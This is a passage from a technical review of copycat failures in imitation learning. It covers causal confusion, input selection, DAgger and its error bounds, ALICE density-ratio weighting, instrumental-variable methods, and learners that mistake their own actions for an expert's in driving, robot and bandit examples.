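De Haan and colleagues explain the mistake with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let X^t = (X_1^t, …, X_n^t) be the policy's inputs at time t, and A^t the expert's action. Some inputs, such as a pedestrian in the road, have arrows to A^t, while the rest, such as the brake light, have none and are called nuisance variables. The previous inputs and action, Z^t = (X^{t−1}, A^{t−1}), have arrows to the current inputs. If a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago and the driver braked, the pedestrian is probably still there and the brake light is on. The driver keeps braking because of the pedestrian, but the light also predicts the braking. They therefore call Z^t a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other.

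When the policy takes over the car, its own actions replace the expert's in Z^t. The light now shows only what the policy did, so it no longer signals a pedestrian, though the right response to a pedestrian has not changed. The notation do(X) means setting the inputs from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into them. A policy that matches p(A | do(X)), the expert's response to inputs set this way, will match the expert however the inputs shift. Only the true causes affect that response. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that matches the expert under every such intervention must have the correct graph.

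The argument is about which inputs a policy should use. It doesn't guarantee that a network will respond correctly to a pedestrian who is much closer than any in the recordings.

Statistical analysis of the recordings can fail to identify the causes. A standard method tests whether an input provides information about A^t beyond what Z^t provides. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The inputs were two true causes of the expert's action and one nuisance variable. On their own, the causes provided 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable provided 0.654. Given Z^t, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so by this test none of the three would count as a cause. The method fails because the car's new position and speed follow exactly from the old ones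 and the previous action, so they add no information once the past is known.

### Training all the candidates at once

Each input either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, so n inputs allow 2^n possible graphs. With 30 inputs, that is more than a billion. De Haan and colleagues avoid training a separate policy for each by training one network on all of them. They describe a graph by a list G of n ones and zeros, and define its policy as

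π_G(X) = f_φ([X ⊙ G, G]).

The product X ⊙ G replaces every input marked 0 in G with zero. The network f_φ also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose actual value is zero. Training draws G at random and minimises the usual error in predicting the expert's action.

This resembles history dropout, except that not all inputs become visible again after training. De Haan and colleagues search for the best G and keep the inputs it marks 0 hidden.

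They propose two ways to search. If an expert is available to answer questions, the search has four steps:

1. Run a mixture of the candidate policies and collect the states that it reaches.
2. In each state, measure how much the candidates disagree, using the average divergence between each candidate's predictions and the mixture's.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the most disagreement.
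4. Score the candidates by how closely they match the expert's answers.

At a red light, a candidate policy that uses the light and one that uses the previous action both brake, so asking the expert would not help to choose between them. If the car is still standing after the light turns green, the first accelerates and the second brakes, and a single answer from the expert shows which is right.

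The alternative is to run a candidate policy for a whole episode and record its total reward. This requires no expert and no reward for each step, but it does require a task with a measurable reward and somewhere safe to run bad policies.

Even with a single network, testing a billion candidates one by one is impossible. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount from a candidate's score:

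score(G) = w_1G_1 + … + w_nG_n + b.

After each test, the search fits the weights w by linear regression to all the results so far. It then draws the next candidate with probability proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where ⟨w, G⟩ is the weighted sum in the score, so promising inputs appear more often. With 30 inputs, it estimates only 31 numbers.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 90 when it uses only the traffic light, 20 with the light and the previous action, 5 with only the previous action, and 10 with neither. On average, including the light raises the reward by 47.5, and including the previous action lowers it by 37.5. The search therefore chooses the light alone. The linear formula predicts a reward of about 74 for that policy instead of 90, but the choice depends only on the signs of the weights. The search could still choose wrongly if an input helped only in combination with another.

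### Results and failures

De Haan and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, the one-legged Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the previous action to the inputs, as an extra number in the first two tasks and as a printed symbol on the screen in the games. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action had lower error but earned less reward than the policy that could not.

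After tens of episodes of searching by reward, the chosen policies on MountainCar and Hopper earned nearly as much reward as policies trained without the previous action. De Haan and colleagues confirmed that the search had found the true causes. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains the learner against a discriminator, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well.

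For the games, the method first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to make each number represent a separate feature. This compression reduced the reward somewhat. On Pong and UpNDown, the method did as well as policies that used the same compression but never saw the printed action. On Enduro, it clearly improved on cloning with the printed action. De Haan and colleagues checked what the search had discarded as irrelevant in Pong by randomising those numbers and rebuilding the images. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable.

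With a small number of queries, the expert-query search earned more reward than DAgger on both MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper.

The difference is so large partly because the search uses the answers to choose among policies that have already been trained, whereas DAgger has to learn its policy from them. The tests also suited the search, since the experimenters had added one harmful input that could be switched off. DAgger's labels can teach a policy how to recover from a situation missing from the recordings, which choosing inputs can't do.

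Expert queries closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper and did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for example, many paddle movements don't affect the score, so a candidate can disagree with the expert often and still play well.

The method also depends on each input representing something separate. To test this, De Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, so that each became a mixture of the car's state and the previous action. The table shows the resulting rewards, where higher is better.

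| Search | Separate inputs | Mixed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes of running candidates | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

When inputs mix the previous action with other information, switching off the action also removes information that the policy needs. Camera images are mixed in this way too, so they are likely to cause the same difficulty. De Haan and colleagues note that they tested their solution only in simple artificial settings.

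One of their results fits their theory less well. GAIL learned roughly as well with the previous action among its inputs as without it, although it does not try to identify causes. Its learner acts throughout training and so is exposed to the consequences of copying. This suggests that feedback may matter more than the causal graph.

### Is anything confounded?

Spencer and colleagues argue that the tests run by De Haan and colleagues contain no confounding. By the usual definition, a state s_t and an action a_t are confounded only if P(a_t | do(s_t)) differs from P(a_t | s_t), meaning that the distribution of actions is different when an experimenter sets the state than when the state is only observed. The supposed confounder, Z^t, is fully observed in these tests, and nothing hidden influences the expert. Behaviour cloning would therefore learn the expert's policy if it had unlimited data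 covering every situation.

On this account, copying results from too little data or from a model that cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. Such a model has to make some errors, and feedback makes them harmful once the model acts.

Spencer and colleagues also reran experiments in which cloning had done badly, using stronger optimisation and different networks. The table gives average rewards for policies trained on 25 expert runs, with and without the previous action as an input.

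| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Including the previous action in the policy's input did no harm on MountainCar, so the failure that De Haan and colleagues found on that task is not inevitable. The extra input may still have hurt performance on Walker2d and Ant, but rewards on both tasks varied widely.

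Spencer and colleagues are right about the definition, but their argument requires recordings that cover every situation, which an expert's recordings rarely do. For example, a policy might respond to a traffic light only in the frame when it turns green, and otherwise repeat its last action. If the recorded driver always sets off at once, this policy makes no errors on the recordings, however long they are. But if it misses that frame on the road, it stays at the green light. A policy that accelerates whenever the light is green fits the recordings equally well and recovers if it misses a frame. An intervention can distinguish the two policies by stopping the car at a light that has been green for ten seconds and asking the expert what to do.

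A shortage of data can't explain every case either. Codevilla and colleagues found that the inertia problem grew with more hours of driving data, and Park and Levine's policies could still do worse with a history even when trained on unlimited demonstrations. These results are consistent with Spencer and colleagues' other explanation, a limited model, and don't require a confounder.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) defend the causal account differently in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. They argue that the false correlation can be modelled as a hidden confounder that affects both earlier states and the expert's current action. This places De Haan and colleagues' problem within a general theory, but it doesn't show that any variable was hidden in the original tests.

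Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis therefore fits those tests better. The remedy can still work, because dropping a harmful input helps a policy with limited data whether or not anything is confounded. Spencer and colleagues accept that the search can need far fewer expert answers than DAgger, and that a truly hidden confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

### When the expert sees more than the policy

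Copying can involve a hidden confounder if the driver sees something the camera misses. For example, a lorry might block the camera's view of a traffic light while the driver can see over it. In the recordings, the driver's last action is good evidence about the light, because pressing the throttle usually means the light is green. But when the policy presses the throttle, its action is no evidence about the light. More recordings would only strengthen the misleading correlation.

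Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study a similar case. Drones film cars on a motorway from above and record their positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a simplified version. The car ahead slows down half the time, and the driver behind accelerates exactly when it does not. The right choice earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the driver always earns 1. A policy cloned from the footage learns only that drivers accelerate half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns 0.5 on average.

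Estimating rewards from the recordings doesn't help. The recorded drivers always earned 1, whether they accelerated or held back, so any policy would appear to earn 1, even one that always accelerates, which actually earns 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues ask when the recordings and a known causal graph are enough to match the expert's results. They call the expert's performance imitable if some policy, computed from the recordings, would achieve the same distribution of results in every world compatible with the graph. Behaviour cloning is enough if the policy receives everything that directly influences the expert's action and no hidden factor affects both that action and another variable. This supports Spencer and colleagues' view of the tests with fully observed inputs.

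For a single decision where the policy sees less than the expert, Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition. Let X be the action and Y the result, and remove the arrows that leave X from the graph. Any remaining association between X and Y must come from common causes. The expert is imitable if and only if the policy can observe a set of variables Z that blocks this association:

(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the graph without the arrows out of X.

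If such a set Z exists, a policy that clones the expert's action from Z alone matches the expert's results. The tail light fails this test because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is right. A hidden influence on the action alone would be harmless. For example, if drivers sometimes sped up because a passenger was in a hurry, a policy could match their results by speeding up equally often at random.

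When a policy makes several decisions in a row, a later action can sometimes correct an earlier one that the policy could not imitate. Bareinboim and colleagues tested an extended condition for such sequences on four causal graphs, with 10,000 random models for each. In the three graphs where imitation was possible, the average gap between policy and expert was 0.04% or 0.05% for policies that used the inputs chosen by the condition. It reached 0.26% for policies that used every available input and 0.27% for policies that used only the observed direct causes of the expert's actions. These differences are small, but they show that De Haan and colleagues' rule of using only the true causes can fail when some variables are hidden. In one of the graphs, a policy needed an input that the expert's action did not directly depend on.

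### A compass in the wind

Only someone who already knows the causal graph can check the condition. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, a March 2026 technical report by Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, shows what this knowledge can achieve. In its main task, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in a wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The learner has only a compass, and the wind disturbs its reading. In the recordings, the compass helps predict the expert's turns, but this relationship changes with the wind.

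Given the causal graph, Tagor and colleagues' method leaves out the compass. To keep the calculation manageable in tasks with a thousand or more steps, they assume that no cause acts over more than a fixed number of steps and that the causal structure stays the same throughout. They also tested a two-legged humanoid, with hidden tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass. The table shows the percentage of successful runs after the hidden conditions changed.

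| Maze | Expert | Cloning with all inputs | Cloning with selected inputs | Best method with selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Removing the misleading input greatly improved the four-legged robot's performance. The large humanoid maze is less informative because even the expert seldom succeeded. Correct inputs were not enough in the longer tasks, because cloned policies gradually drifted into states the expert had never visited. The best methods in the last column also train on the learner's own experience.

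Tagor and colleagues also tested three other learning methods, which earned similar rewards with and without the compass or vibration sensor while the hidden conditions were the same as in the recordings. A difference appeared only when the conditions changed. In this respect the compass is more like grass in a cow picture than like the previous action, because a policy that copies its previous action can fail as soon as it starts to drive. De Haan and colleagues' search has a limit here, since running candidates in the original wind would probably not have shown that the compass was harmful.

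### Instruments in place of experiments

Economists have long used instrumental variables when they can't run an experiment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a naive analysis might suggest that higher prices increase sales. Fuel prices also affect ticket prices, but they are unrelated to how many people want to travel. If sales fall when expensive fuel pushes up ticket prices, the ticket price itself is probably responsible. The fuel price is an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause, has no link to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through that cause.

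In imitation learning, past states can serve as the instrument. Suppose a pilot steers a drone against sideways drift, in gusts that last two time steps. The current drift is s = z + u, where z is drift left over from before the gust and u is the effect of the gust. The pilot corrects half of the drift, but the gust also disturbs the recorded action, so a = −0.5s + u. If z and u are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between a and s is zero, and a cloned policy would learn to ignore drift. But z is independent of the gust, and the action changes on average by −0.5 for each unit of z, so comparing actions with the earlier drift recovers the pilot's real rule.

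Shao and colleagues generalise this to policies that use a history h_t. They assume that the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus hidden noise, and that the noise becomes independent of its earlier values after k steps. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument, and the right policy π_h satisfies

𝔼[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

Nothing known k steps ago should predict the policy's errors. The algorithm first learns to generate plausible current histories and actions from the older history, then trains the policy on these examples. In simulated ticket pricing and robot control, it did better than earlier causal methods. The engineer must know k or an upper limit for it, and a larger k makes the instrument weaker because older history predicts the present less well.

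In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find a past state in the recordings that can serve as an instrument. An earlier method by Swamy and colleagues always used the state one step back, and its performance dropped sharply when Zeng and colleagues made each disturbance affect three consecutive actions instead of two. Their own method fits a rule with each candidate instrument in turn, then checks whether the rule's errors depend on that candidate, which would show that the candidate is invalid.

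With enough expert runs, the test chose correctly more than 80% of the time for every noise distribution tested. But if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, every candidate passes. The method also assumes that the hidden influence works the same way throughout the recordings.

These methods are designed for disturbances that the expert did not intend, and they would probably do little to prevent copying at a red light. Information from k frames earlier can hardly predict the rare frame when the action changes, so a copycat policy nearly satisfies the equation above. Shao also warns that the assumptions behind instrumental variables are often strong and may not hold in practice.

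### Why a classifier cannot run the experiment

Someone could apply the first half of De Haan and colleagues' method to cow pictures by training one network on every combination of features such as shape, colour and background. Choosing among the combinations would be difficult, because a rule based on shape and a rule based on grass both do well on the dataset, and running them on the same pictures again provides no new evidence.

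A driving policy can get new evidence by acting. If it copies its previous action, the car stays stopped at a green light and earns little reward. A classifier gets no such evidence from its answers, so only a label can reveal its mistakes. Bareinboim and colleagues make a related distinction between learning by seeing and learning by doing, and place supervised learning under seeing.

People can still run experiments for a classifier. They can paste the cow onto a beach and ask an annotator what animal it is, much as they can ask a driver what to do at a light that has long been green. But this requires new pictures or labels, which a fixed dataset doesn't provide. Remedies for classifiers have to get the missing information from other sources, such as group labels, several training environments, or someone's knowledge that the background is irrelevant.

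## Copying as a product of feedback: expert correction

A copycat policy that keeps braking at a green light puts the car in a situation that no recording contains, and an engineer can ask an expert what to do there. Spencer and colleagues attribute copying to this feedback between the policy's actions and the situations it faces, while de Haan and colleagues call it causal confusion. On either account, the expert's answers can correct the copying.

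### How DAgger works

The standard way to collect such answers is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It has five steps:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. Let the policy act, and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
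4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can share control in step 2. In round i, the policy that acts is

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i,

where π* is the expert, π̂_i is the current learner, and β_i is the probability that the expert chooses the action at any given step. Sharing control keeps a weak early policy from collecting answers about states that later policies will never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule often works best, with the expert in control for the first round and the learner in control from then on.

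DAgger changes which rule fits the data best. In the recording of 1,000 frames, copying the previous action is wrong in 10 frames and responding to the lights is wrong in 20. Suppose a policy trained on this recording learns to copy, then stops at a red light and stays there for 200 frames after the light turns green. The expert labels all 200 frames "throttle", but the previous action in each is the policy's own braking. Once these frames are added to the training data, copying is wrong in 210 of 1,200 frames (17.5%), while responding to the lights is still wrong in only 20 (1.7%). Keyframe weighting has to find the few recorded frames that contradict copying and give them more weight, whereas DAgger collects new ones, and collects more the longer the policy stays at the light.

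Researchers still use the method. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), for example, applies it to language-model agents, with a teacher policy as the expert.

### What one error costs

Ross and colleagues compare two bounds on how much worse a policy can perform than the expert. Let a run last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. Let e be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps.

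Behaviour cloning measures e on the expert's states. Until its first error, the policy stays in states that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that it makes a first error at some point in the run is at most Te. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where its training puts no limit on further errors. These could cost up to 1 at every remaining step, or T at most. Multiplying the two gives

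J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

Now suppose that e is the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. Imagine that the expert takes over for the last step of the run, then for the last two, and so on back to the start. Each change replaces one of the learner's actions with the expert's, and the expert is in control from then on. The two actions differ with an average probability of e. When they do, the learner's action adds at most u, the highest cost that one wrong action can have if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the T replacements gives

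J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe.

With T = 100, e = 0.01 and u = 1, the first bound on the extra cost is 100 and the second is 1. A run of 100 steps can cost at most 100, so the first bound excludes no possible outcome.

The first bound describes a worst case, but relying on previous outputs can do a good deal of this damage. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which a predictor uses the previous output in a sequence to predict the next. It errs with probability e when it receives the correct previous output. When it has to use its own, the expected number of mistakes can reach

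T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)] / (4e) + 1/2.

For the same T and e, that is about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one when the previous output is always correct.

The second bound is useful only if u is small. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1. For other costs, u depends on how easily the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If a car wrongly brakes at a green light, an expert who takes over can drive off at once, so the mistake causes only a short delay. But an expert who takes over a drone after it has hit a tree can do nothing, so u may be as large as T, which makes the second bound no better than the first.

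DAgger also needs a low error on the learner's states. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies has a cost that exceeds the expert's by at most uTe_N plus a constant. Here e_N is the lowest average error any single available policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds. It may be high if recoveries are hard to learn.

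The proof also requires a no-regret training method, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but this generally isn't true of neural networks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the bounds do not guarantee good performance with limited data. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), the success of autonomous drone flights stopped rising after one round of DAgger.

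### When recordings are enough

Only some imitation problems need an expert who is available to give corrections. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so enough data brings e close to zero and cloning works. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) summarises a stronger result from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state and is one of B policies that the learner can choose from. After N recorded runs, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about R log B / N, where R is the highest possible total reward. This bound does not depend separately on the length of a run,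 and no interactive method can improve on it in general if the expert has to label whole runs.

Spencer and colleagues call the middle regime "Goldilocks". The learner can't represent the expert exactly, so some error remains, but the expert visits every state that the learner will reach, even if only rarely. They measure this with the density ratio, which is how many times more often the learner visits a state than the expert does. If ρ_π and ρ_π* are the two distributions of states and the ratio never exceeds C, cloning satisfies

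J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCue, T²e).

With the earlier numbers and C = 5, the extra cost is at most 5.

In the hard regime, the learner can't represent the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits, so the density ratio is infinite. The recordings contain no examples of recovering from those states, and only further queries to the expert can guarantee an error that grows linearly with T.

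The red light example can fall into different regimes depending on what counts as the same state. The 1,000-frame recording has five starts, so the car stands at a green light in five frames, or 0.5% of the total. A copycat policy that spends half its drive standing at green lights visits that state 100 times as often. With C = 100, the bound for the middle regime is 100, the same as the worst case. But a policy with an observation history can distinguish a light that has just turned green from one that has been green for several frames. The recorded driver always set off at once and never reached the second state, so the ratio of the policy's visits to the driver's is infinite there. Recordings of a driver who sometimes reacts late would include some of these missing states.

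Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is relatively common in real applications. The red light example is a reason to doubt this, because a longer history divides situations more finely and leaves more of them without any recorded example.

### Why importance weights become circular

Importance weighting is a standard remedy for covariate shift in classifiers when the distribution of inputs in use is known. Suppose 1% of the cows in the training pictures stand on sand, but 40% will where the classifier is used. Each picture on sand then gets a weight of 40 and every other picture about 0.6, so that the weighted training set matches the proportions in use. An engineer can calculate these weights before training, and they stay correct afterwards because the classifier's labels do not affect where cows stand.

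The states that a policy encounters in use depend on the policy that training produces. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. In the red-light example, a copycat policy is standing at a green light 100 times as often as the expert, so the five frames that show this state get a weight of 100. A policy trained with that weight may set off promptly and spend hardly more time at green lights than the expert did. The right weight would then be close to 1, but training with a weight of 1 would produce a copycat again.

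Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), deals with this by combining the losses from successive rounds, much as DAgger combines data. It needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator to find out which states it reaches.
2. For each recorded state s, estimate the density ratio r̂(s).
3. Multiply the error on each recorded example by this estimate, which gives the loss 𝔼[r̂(s) · ℓ(π(s), a*)], where a* is the expert's recorded action.
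4. Add this loss to those from earlier rounds, train a new policy on the total, and repeat.

If the weighted error is at most e and the estimated ratios are off by at most γ on average, the policy's cost satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tu(e + γ).

With T = 100, u = 1, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.02, the extra cost is at most 3. Estimated ratios can be unreasonably large, so Spencer and colleagues often raise them to a power between 0 and 1.

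Training a separate policy for each time step, in order, also avoids the circular dependence between a policy and the states it is trained on. The earlier policies are already fixed, so running them in the simulator reveals which states the next policy will encounter. This is impractical for long tasks, since a drive of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies.

A second version of ALICE compares the states that the policy's actions lead to with the states the expert reached. It doesn't need a finite density ratio, but it requires that the learner can always return to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. A car that has stopped ten metres short of the line can't do this, and Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is often very strong.

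The case for ALICE is mainly theoretical, because ordinary cloning already performed nearly as well as the expert in most of Spencer and colleagues' tests, leaving little room for improvement. The weighted version, like other weighting methods, also can't help in states the expert never visited.

### A policy's own actions as false evidence

Feedback causes a different problem when the expert knows something that the policy can't observe, as with the traffic light hidden behind a lorry.

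*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so in the recordings the opened box always contains it. A model trained on these recordings has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its data contained one, although the correct probability is one half. The error comes from treating the model's own choice as evidence about the boxes, as the expert's choice was. Ortega and colleagues therefore argue that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, which provide no information about hidden causes.

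The same mistake leads to copying in a task with repeated choices. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of a bandit problem from Ortega and colleagues, in which the learner repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull. One arm is correct throughout an episode, and the expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner receives positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong.

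Suppose there are five arms, the expert errs 5% of the time, and 40% of the feedback is reversed. The learner starts with a probability of 20% for each arm. It pulls arm 3, which is wrong, and receives negative feedback. Two ratios determine how the odds that arm 3 is correct, compared with any one other arm, should change:

- An expert would pull arm 3 with probability 0.95 if it were correct. If another arm were correct, the expert's 5% of errors would be spread over four arms, so the probability would be 0.0125. The ratio is 76.
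- Negative feedback has a probability of 0.4 if arm 3 is correct and 0.6 if it is wrong. The ratio is 2/3.

If the learner treats the pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds of arm 3 by 76 × 2/3, or about 51. The probability of arm 3 then rises from 20% to 93%, even though the feedback was negative. If it treats the pull as its own, it multiplies the odds by only 2/3, and the probability falls to 14%.

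In the first case, the learner will almost certainly pull arm 3 again, and another negative response will multiply the odds by 51 again. No amount of negative feedback can correct the mistake, because each pull counts for more than the feedback that follows it. In the second case, ten negative responses in a row would reduce the odds to less than 2% of their original value.

In the original problem, the expert was right only 60% of the time, and the best arm gave a reward 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of learner. Of the three learners that treated their own pulls as the expert's, one chose the same wrong arm in 19 rounds and earned five rewards, another found the best arm, and the third mostly repeated a wrong one. The learners that treated their pulls as their own tried more arms at first, but all three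 chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

Swamy and colleagues varied the expert's error rate and the share of reversed feedback, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps with five arms. Learners that treated their pulls as their own matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The other learners showed sharp phase transitions, where a slight change in either rate turned success into failure. When they failed, they kept repeating their first arm and so were right in only one episode out of five.

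The same arithmetic may explain why the change is so sudden. With a 5% expert error and 1% of the feedback reversed, a wrong pull followed by negative feedback multiplies the odds by 76 × 1/99, or about 0.77, so the learner gradually abandons the arm. With 2% reversed, the factor is 76 × 2/98, or about 1.55, so every wrong pull strengthens the mistake. If the expert errs more often, each pull is weaker evidence, and the learner can cope with noisier feedback. Swamy and colleagues also observed this pattern and relate it to the density ratio, since a less reliable expert's runs look more like the learner's.

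These learners calculated with known probabilities instead of training on data, so the experiment isolates the effect of treating past pulls as evidence. A cloned policy makes this mistake because the expert chose every past action in its training data. To correct it, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. The learner chooses and takes an action, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability of the expert's action.

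This is very similar to DAgger, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the reason is different. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert has hidden information, cloning remains biased no matter how much data it has or how flexible the model is.

Recordings cannot replace the expert here, even if they contain every possible sequence of pulls and feedback. Suppose the recorded expert pulled arm 1 and the learner chooses arm 3. The recording doesn't show what feedback arm 3 would have given, so training can't continue from it. An engineer could switch to a recording that begins with arm 3, but arm 3 was probably the correct arm in that episode, so the switch would change the hidden fact partway through.

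### Hidden speeds and the limits of the guarantee

Swamy and colleagues also tested cloning and DAgger on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert always received the target speed. On HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal of whether it was running too fast or too slowly. On Ant, it didn't receive the target until step 200. With each method, the researchers trained one policy on the current state alone and another on a history of five steps.

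Adding the history lowered the cloned policies' average reward on both robots. It caused no such sharp drop for DAgger, whose policies in the end predicted the expert's actions better with a history than without. The comparison uses four training runs per method. DAgger also had far more of the expert's answers, since it added nine rounds of 20 or 25 episodes to the 25 recordings both methods used. The extra data may explain part of its advantage over cloning, but not why a history harmed the cloned policies.

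Their theory concerns very long runs, where a learner has time to discover the hidden fact. For methods like DAgger, the average gap to the expert at each step is eventually at most the long-run error on the learner's own states, multiplied by a factor for how hard it is to recover from a mistake, so early errors stop mattering. For cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors over the whole run, so early errors can have a lasting effect.

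Swamy and colleagues show that cloning can do this badly with the example of a policy that walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate approaches zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after 100 steps is only 1 in 101. DAgger's guarantee would not be much better here, because the expert could not climb back up either.

Swamy and colleagues conclude from these results that interaction is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent latching and the build-up of errors. They argue that strong guarantees are therefore difficult to give for the offline remedies of Wen, Chuang and their colleagues, which include the adversary, keyframe weighting, PrimeNet and the prediction of changes in the action. They also doubt that the gains in simulation would necessarily carry over to the real world.

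The claim that interaction is sufficient depends on several conditions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout the episode, and the history must eventually reveal it. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's early mistakes with only a limited loss of performance. Some policy available to the learner must also match the expert in the long run. A target speed can meet these conditions, but a traffic light hidden behind a lorry may not, because the light keeps changing and the camera may never show what colour it was.

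The claim that interaction is necessary applies to the worst case. Swamy and colleagues accept that cloning can match the expert when the learner has the same information, a flexible enough model and enough data. Other kinds of hidden influence also allow offline solutions. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues use past states as instrumental variables to get a consistent method from recordings alone, although its error bound still grows with T². They say that methods that act in the environment without consulting an expert are inconsistent in that setting, so acting is not always sufficient.

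Wen, Chuang and their colleagues measured improvements, but without a guarantee, an engineer can't infer from those improvements that the same remedy will work on another task.

### What interaction supplies

Interaction can provide several kinds of information, and a method may provide only some of them. Interaction can take the learner to new states, where the expert can provide the correct action. It can add histories to the training data in which the learner chose the past actions. It can also show the effects of running the policy, such as whether the car ever drives away from the traffic light.

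| Method | New states | Expert's answers in them | Learner's own actions in the history | Test of the policy's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from recordings | No | No | No | No |
| Noise added while the expert demonstrates | Near the expert's path | Yes | No, but the noise alters some actions | No |
| Search by reward (de Haan and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ALICE | Yes, in a simulator | No | Only for setting weights | Yes |
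| Human takeover | Until the human takes over | After the takeover | Mainly at the moment of takeover | Yes |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The expert's answers are of limited use against copying if the examples lack history. For example, an engineer might show the expert single photographs of green lights and add the answer "throttle" to the training data. The new examples show how to respond to a light, but none shows a car that has just been braking. A policy could still learn to use the light when it has no history and to copy the previous action whenever it has one. History dropout also fails to rule this out.

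A computer can easily log who chose each past action. In the bandit problem, this information alone determines whether the learner succeeds. But every step in a log from expert recordings would be labeled "expert", so the log becomes informative only once the learner has acted.

Testing a policy by its effects can expose copying without an expert, as in de Haan and colleagues' reward-guided search, but it gives less information about which action was wrong. A learner may also need many attempts to find a recovery that an expert can provide directly.

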